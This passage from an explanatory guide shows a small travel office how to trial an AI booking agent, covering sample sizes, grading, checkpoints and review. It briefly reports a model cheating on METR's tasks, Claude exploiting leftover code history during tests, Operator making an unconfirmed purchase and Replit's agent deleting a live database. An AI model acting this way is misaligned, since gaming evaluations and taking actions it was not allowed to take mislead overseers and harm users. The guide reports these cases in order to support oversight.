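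If the tool fails the first, third or last check, the office has reason to keep real data out of it until someone fixes the problem. The office might accept a few failures on the second check if employees can see that something has gone wrong and call the travel desk instead. Passing all seven checks doesn't prove that the tool is secure, and software that holds passport details also needs a review by a specialist. If the office isn't willing to pay for one, it can leave out passport details and use the tool only for dates, destinations and budgets.

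## Running a trial of one's own

The checks on the travel tool test only that software. To find out whether the agent can handle a month of bookings, the office has to give it that kind of work and count how often the bookings come out right. Most of the effort goes into decisions the office should make before the first run, because after seeing some results it will be tempted to decide in the agent's favour.

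### Before the first run

The office should start by writing down what the records must contain for a run to count as a success. For a simple trip, that might be one flight and one hotel reservation, in the right name and within the spending limit, with no other charges. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two coordinators disagree about what a vague request meant, the office can decide that the right result is for the agent to ask the employee.

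It also needs a rule for shortcuts, such as getting under a spending limit by splitting one hotel stay into two bookings. The office should choose this rule before seeing any results, because the choice can change the answer completely, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated instead left so little data on long tasks that, as R&D World reports, the confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

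The office next sets a pass mark, say 28 correct bookings out of 30. An agent that is right 80% of the time would pass only about 4% of such trials, while one that is right 95% of the time would pass 81%. Requiring all 30 would reject the better agent nearly four times in five. The office may also want to fail the agent for a single severe mistake, such as charging the wrong client. Everyone involved should also write down a prediction before the trial, so they can compare it with the result and learn how far to trust their impressions of the next agent.

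The tasks should be chosen at random from real work. The office can number last quarter's requests and draw thirty. If the coordinator picks them herself, she will pick the ones she remembers. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. That is good advice for a company trying to improve its agent, but a buyer who used such a list to estimate how often an agent succeeds would get too low a figure.

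The agent should then attempt each task several times, starting from the same clean copy of the records each time. The office should move from short tasks to longer ones in stages, and someone should log every hint, correction and restart. The grader should be someone who didn't set up the trial and doesn't know who made each booking. The office should mix in some of the coordinator's own bookings so that the grader can't assume the agent made them all. Grading hers also shows how often she makes mistakes.

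### How little a few successes prove

The lowest success rate that would produce *n* successes in a row at least 5% of the time is 0.05^(1/*n*). Statisticians call this the 95% lower bound.

| Successes with no failures | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

Three perfect trips are therefore compatible with an agent that fails nearly two-thirds of the time. To support a claim of "at least 90%", the office needs 29 straight successes, or 45 successes in 46 trips if the agent fails once. A spreadsheet may make the agent look more reliable than the trial shows. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero after a perfect record, even though the true success rate may be well below 100%.

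These bounds assume that the runs are independent. If the airline's site is down all afternoon, ten failures that day are closer to one independent failure than to ten. The bounds also assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work to come. A trial on February's requests, mostly short trips within Europe, gives no lower bound for summer requests for long journeys that require visas.

### Another run or another task

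A trial needs different trips to show how well the agent will do on the rest of the company's travel, because thirty runs of the Lisbon request would show only how dependably it books that trip.

Milletarì and Kundu's framework separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a tester runs each of *M* tasks *N* times, the variance of the average success rate (the square of its standard error) is:

(τ² + *w*/*N*) / *M*

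Here τ² measures how much the agent's true success rate varies from task to task, and *w* measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second part, while extra tasks reduce both. Suppose the agent's success rates on different trips are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the office can afford 60 runs:

| How the office uses 60 runs | Standard error of the average |
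|---|---|
| 1 task, 60 times | 29.3 points |
| 6 tasks, 10 times each | 12.9 points |
| 20 tasks, 3 times each | 8.3 points |
| 60 tasks, once each | 6.5 points |

For estimating the average alone, running new tasks is always more useful than repeating old ones. But an average can stay steady while individual results change a lot. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a test in which one agent ran the same 32 cases five times. Its overall score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but it passed only 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. By repeating tasks, the office can find the ones with mixed results and decide which bookings someone should check. Running 20 tasks three times each is a reasonable compromise.

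*New Report*, from NIST, the US government's standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. It warns that two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. So even if a vendor's agent really did beat a rival on a published test, a buyer may have little reason to expect it to do better on other tasks.

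Small differences between agents take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement on a set of 500 programming tasks takes about nine passes through the set for each agent. A one-point improvement takes 36, while a ten-point improvement might show up in a single pass. With thirty tasks, the office can tell an agent that usually works from one that usually doesn't, but it can't rank two that are a few points apart.

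### A staged trial

Suppose the office sorts last quarter's work by how long it took the coordinator. The ten-minute tasks are simple return trips. The one-hour tasks involve several stops or a traveller who changes plans, and the four-hour tasks are team meetings with a shared budget. The office should use her recorded times if it has them, because guesses can be far off. METR found that only about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the task's actual length.

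The office draws tasks at random from each group and sets pass marks of 28 out of 30, 10 out of 12 and 5 out of 5. Only the first run of each task counts toward these marks, because repeating a task doesn't test a new one. The office lacks the resources to repeat the four-hour tasks. The counts below are invented.

| Coordinator's time | Tasks | Right on the first run | 95% lower bound | Right on all three runs |
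|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 | 29 | 85% | 26 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 10 | 56% | 7 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 3 | 19% | not repeated |

After the ten-minute stage, the office can be fairly confident that the agent gets at least 85% of such trips right. It can't yet claim 90%, even though 29 out of 30 is 97%. Four of the trips went wrong in at least one run, so someone should read the logs of the failed runs. If all four travellers had two surnames, the office has found a weakness it can try to fix.

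The agent's estimated success rate on the one-hour tasks is 83%, but the true rate could be as low as 56%. The agent may be no worse at these tasks than at the shorter ones. If length made no difference, the three first-run failures in these two stages would still be at least this concentrated in the one-hour tasks about one time in five.

Three successes in five four-hour tasks aren't enough to show that the agent succeeds even a quarter of the time. The two failures are more informative, because an agent that succeeded 95% of the time would fail two or more tasks out of five only about 2% of the time. The office can therefore be fairly sure that this agent's success rate on four-hour tasks is below 95%.

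The weakest step in the trial is using these results to predict the whole month, which takes the coordinator twenty hours. The forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve and on one or two results. A curve like METR's, fitted to the three first-run results, gives the agent about a 24% chance of getting a connected twenty-hour job entirely right. A constant hazard rate, starting from 60% success at four hours, gives 0.6⁵, or 8%. One more success among the five longest tasks would have raised that 8% to 33%, and one fewer would have cut it to 1%. The month may also include work, such as chasing refunds, that none of the shorter tasks contained.

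METR has the same difficulty, even with far more data. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR found that fitting different reasonable curves changed Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. When METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though its record had improved, because the fitted curve became steeper. Similarly, a few more ten-minute bookings could change the office's forecast for the month without adding any evidence about long jobs.

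### How trials go wrong

A tester who hasn't fixed the number of runs will tend to stop when things are going well. An agent that is right 80% of the time needs only about 42 runs, on average, to produce ten successes in a row. The usual sign of this problem is a trial that had no planned length and ended on a success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results. Stopping early is fine if the tester set the rule for it beforehand. With a pass mark of 28 out of 30, the agent has failed the trial at its third failure, and the remaining runs are unnecessary.

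Testers also rescue agents without meaning to distort the results. Someone sees the agent about to book a trip to the wrong Portland, types "Oregon", and later remembers the run as a success. Such help is common on long tasks. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents did for researchers in a recent six-month period involved at least one human intervention. If the agent does noticeably worse when its usual tester is away, the log probably omits some of that tester's help. If the agent will work unattended, a rescued run should count as a failure.

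If a verdict changes after someone looks up the actual reservation, the grader was judging by appearance. Using another AI model as the grader may not solve this. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge individual steps in agents' work and found a significant bias towards favourable verdicts. Trained people, judging the same steps independently, agreed on 89.1% of them, so the office should expect some disagreements to discuss.

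Grading can also be too harsh. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench test, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the test's faults and used a less restrictive scaffold. When an agent fails the same task every time, the office should check the task for faults before concluding that the agent can't do it.

Another drawback of old requests is that the company's email and calendars may still contain the itineraries the coordinator booked. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by looking through the history of code changes left by earlier trials. An agent that does much better on last quarter's trips than on this week's may also be finding old answers, and its log should show which files it opened. The office can prevent this by removing the old bookings from the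 test copy.

Finally, the vendor may change the product during the trial. Between March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code made its work worse for some users, although the underlying models stayed the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one of them cut the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Anthropic says that at first it had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation, and that its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

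A sudden shift in results is a sign of such a change, but a small office would probably miss it. Recording the version and settings with every run is more dependable. The trial should also use the same computing setup as the real work. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one programming test differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous computing resources.

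### When long runs cost too much

Twenty-nine tasks that would each take the coordinator four hours add up to 116 hours of work. The agent might do them cheaply, but someone would still have to prepare each task and check the result.

The office can save money by testing the job in segments. It can divide the work of arranging a team meeting at points where someone can check the records, such as after the agent has collected everyone's dates and after it has booked the flights. The office can then rely on its existing results for routine segments, such as simple flight bookings, and run new tests on the doubtful ones. Testing every segment equally would save little, since four one-hour segments take as long as one four-hour job.

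If a segment starts from perfect records, the trial won't show problems the agent would have carried over from earlier work. Some runs should therefore start from records that contain a mistake, such as a wrong spending limit, to test whether the agent notices it. A few complete runs are still needed to check that the agent can work through the segments in sequence.

The grader should judge the records at the end of each segment instead of counting correct steps. In Fan and colleagues' study, 47% of the steps in failed customer-service runs were correct. The model with the lowest overall success rate also had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes.

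The office can also try a few deliberately hard cases first. If the agent charges the wrong client on the second one, the office has avoided paying for a long trial. Passing them all is reassuring, but it doesn't give a lower bound on the agent's success rate in ordinary work, because the cases weren't chosen at random and the ones people find hard may not be hard for the agent. The office should leave these results out when it calculates that rate.

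If the office can do only five long runs, even five successes would support only the claim that the agent succeeds at least 55% of the time. More long tasks can narrow the uncertainty. METR reports that when it increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, as part of a larger expansion, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The office can collect its own long tasks gradually by having the agent work on a copy of each new team meeting while the coordinator arranges the real one. The extra work is mostly checking the agent's version, and the agent can't copy the coordinator's bookings as long as it can't see them.

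## Deciding how much of the task to hand over

The travel office can learn from a trial roughly how often the agent succeeds. To decide how much work to hand over, it also needs to know how much harm an unnoticed failure would do, how much effort it takes to check the work, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

Suppose the agent gets 90% of the month's forty bookings right. A coordinator who earns $30 an hour would spend twenty hours, or $600, making the bookings herself. It takes her ten minutes, or $5, to review one of the agent's bookings before the agent pays, and she spots four mistakes out of five. Correcting a mistake she spots costs $10. These figures are invented and leave out the agent's fee and the coordinator's own mistakes.

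| | A missed mistake costs $400 | A missed mistake costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator makes every booking | $600 | $600 |
| Agent books, coordinator reviews | $552 | $248 |
| Agent books alone | $1,600 | $80 |

A wrong non-refundable ticket might cost $400, while a wrong hotel booking with free cancellation might cost $20 of somebody's time. So the office should review the tickets and let the agent book hotels without review, even though the agent is equally accurate at both.

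In an average month, this agent gets four bookings wrong, and fewer than one is still wrong after review. A 90% success rate can therefore be good enough for an assistant whose work somebody reviews, but not for a system that buys expensive tickets without review. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because programmers look at the code before it takes effect.

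More generally, let *p* be the agent's success rate, *d* the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches, *L* the cost of a missed mistake, *r* the cost of correcting a caught one, and *c* the cost of the review. A review is worth its cost when:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *r*) > *c*

With the office's figures, that is true once a missed mistake costs more than $72.50. If the agent were right 99% of the time, the threshold would be $635, so a better agent needs fewer reviews. But an average cost is a poor guide to rare disasters. If the agent could email passport numbers to a stranger, the office should take away the agent's access to those numbers.

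### Dividing a job with checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in a task where someone checks the work so far before the agent continues. Suppose a job has 40 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. Without checkpoints, it completes the job 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, of the time.

Now suppose the office divides the job into four blocks of ten steps, checks each block, and has the agent redo a failed block once. The agent gets a block right on the first try 81.7% of the time and within two tries 96.7% of the time, so it completes all four blocks 87% of the time.

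If the checks catch only 70% of failed blocks, each block ends up right with probability 0.817 + (0.183 × 0.7 × 0.817), or 92.2%, and the whole job 72% of the time. Suppose the office also checks the second attempt and stops the job if it finds another failure:

| | Job done correctly | Office knows the job failed | Failure goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Perfect checks | 87% | 13% | 0% |
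| Checks that catch 70% | 72% | 6% | 21% |

The coordinator can take over a job that she knows has failed, so the last column matters most.

Like the earlier estimates, this one assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent doesn't repair its mistakes. It also assumes that the checks never reject good work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That last assumption is wrong if the agent misreads the name of every traveller with two surnames. Most importantly, the estimate assumes that the office can undo a failed block completely. If the block included a non-refundable ticket, the second attempt would buy another one.

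A single perfect check at the end, followed by one rerun of the whole job if necessary, would give only a 69% chance of success. It would also take the agent 62 steps on average, compared with 45 for the four perfect checks, because one bad step would mean redoing the whole job.

### Where to put the checks

The most important place for an agent to stop for approval is just before an action that nobody can undo. An agent that books an office's travel can search, compare and fill in forms freely, then stop before it pays. Telling it to ask first may not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The office can guard against this with a payment card that requires an employee's approval for each charge.

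A check is also useful after any step that much later work depends on, such as recording each department's spending limit. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents passed along reports containing false figures. The false figures remained in the reports 60.7% of the time with no checks, 58.4% with a check only at the end, and 16.2% with a check after every agent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of early checks, because no agent could correct anything after the final check, whereas an office can send a bad itinerary back. In about a third of the cases where a check caught the error, the next agent failed to pass on the correction, so the office should look again after asking for a change.

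*Sherlock* (2025), a system for running agents, finds the steps that matter most by introducing faults on purpose and comparing the damage they do. The office could do this on a test copy by changing one spending limit, one date and one hotel address, then counting the bookings that each change spoils.

Some checks are worth adding simply because they cost so little. Software can compare every passenger's name with the staff list in a second.

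Checks along the way also save people from searching a long record for the original mistake. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on tasks that included travel planning. When the result was wrong, people usually read the record from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers then built a model that times checks to minimise the total time spent finding errors, correcting them and redoing the work. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred its intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them.

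### When checking costs more than it saves

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for an agent that repeats each step until a perfect check accepts it. If a check costs *c* times as much as a step, and each attempt fails with probability ε, a job of *n* steps has an average cost of:

*n*(1 + *c*) / (1 − ε)

The same reasoning works for whole blocks. For the 40-step job, the table gives the average total cost, measured in steps, if a check costs the same however much work it covers:

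| Cost of one check | Check every step | Check every ten steps | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 steps | **45** | 49 | 90 |
| 1 step | 82 | **54** | 92 |
| 10 steps | 449 | **98** | 112 |
| 30 steps | 1,265 | 196 | **157** |

Quick automatic checks should run after every step, but checks by a person take enough time that the office should save them for a few points. When a check takes as much effort as 30 steps, it is more efficient to let the agent finish and start again if the result is wrong, provided nothing irreversible happens on the way.

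*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also treats checking as a fixed cost for a whole chain of AI steps. In its economic model, a firm may do best to leave a step to AI even if a person would do it better. Suppose the coordinator is slightly better than the agent at choosing seats. If she takes over that step, the agent has to stop mid-booking, and she has to check its work before she continues. Slightly better seats may not be worth the interruption.

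It is realistic to assume that checking takes a fixed amount of work when the final result reveals any earlier mistake. The assumption is less realistic for a decision between two teams that want the same budget. To check that decision, a manager would have to read the same emails and weigh the same arguments as someone making it, so the agent would save her little time. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study said they would rather do a task than check every step of it. The office should do such work itself, or let the agent do it unchecked only where a bad choice hardly matters.

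### What people want to approve

People seem to give an agent more freedom for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. For each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted to approve the agent's action and how much they trusted it. For sending an email to a professor, the averages were 4.65 for approval and 3.10 for trust. For checking which version of an assignment to submit, a task with higher stakes, they were 2.40 and 3.80.

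All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One objected despite having told the agent to send it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", regret that the agent acted at all, even competently. They suggest that people want control over actions that are irreversible and visible to others.

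That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The email differed from the other tasks in several ways, and the students also rated it the least successful. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. Another agent might also have shown them a draft.

In a larger survey, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about imagined tasks. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional work. The researchers conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while a person keeps the final say. However, people explicitly asked for review, approval or a similar power in only 8.8% of the written answers. They may not think to ask for such control until an agent has sent something in their name.

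### Learning or complacency

In records of real use, experienced users give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a request and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

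Anthropic interprets this as people learning to stop approving every action and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges other explanations, including that experienced users may attempt harder tasks and that Claude Code asks for approval by default until people change the setting. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. All the accounts compared were less than five months old, so anyone with 750 sessions had used the product several times a day.

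Neither figure measures whether people stepped in at the right moments, which requires knowing which mistakes they missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

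This looks much more like complacency than learning, at least within a session. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing these requests with an automatic check. But a check that catches only 13.6% of failed blocks would be nearly useless. In the 40-step example, it would raise the chance of success only from 45% to 49%.

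Anthropic also found that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. Most single actions are harmless, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the office still has some reason to ask its staff for a few substantial decisions instead of dozens of small ones.

Even at OpenAI, where people work closely with agents, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention. Agents there were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August 2026, so researchers could hardly have watched all of it. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that proportion doesn't show how many of the successes would have failed without help. It does suggest that an office shouldn't assign tasks of that length and expect that nobody will need to step in.

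Reviewers can become less careful even after they learn where to look for mistakes. To check for this, the office could occasionally add an invented booking with a known mistake to those awaiting review. If the coordinator catches nine out of ten of these mistakes in March and four out of ten in June, her reviews have become less useful, however confident she feels.

### Too much freedom or too little

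Delegating too much can do serious damage, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database. Refusing to delegate has a less obvious cost. In the example with free cancellation, an office that makes every hotel booking by hand spends $520 a month more than one that lets an agent book and accepts a few mistakes.

Anthropic thinks people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, without the jumps one would expect if new models were the only cause. Some people were therefore letting the agent work for longer, but turn length doesn't measure whether the work was good. Anthropic's data on its own staff is more relevant. From August to December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.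 But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and better models could explain both changes.

Giving an agent more freedom is easier when few of its actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public service for developers were irreversible. At that rate, a job with 200 actions would include one or two. The office could require approval for those and leave the rest to the agent.

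A company should decide separately for each kind of work whether to give the agent more freedom. Neither an early success in a demonstration nor several good months of hotel bookings justifies letting the agent negotiate refunds unsupervised. Any new kind of task should start under review, and existing kinds should go through another short trial when the model or scaffold changes.

Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests over time, because agents rely on databases and formats that change. The cost of a mistake can change too. If a hotel ends free cancellation, the office needs to review those bookings even if the agent is as accurate as before.
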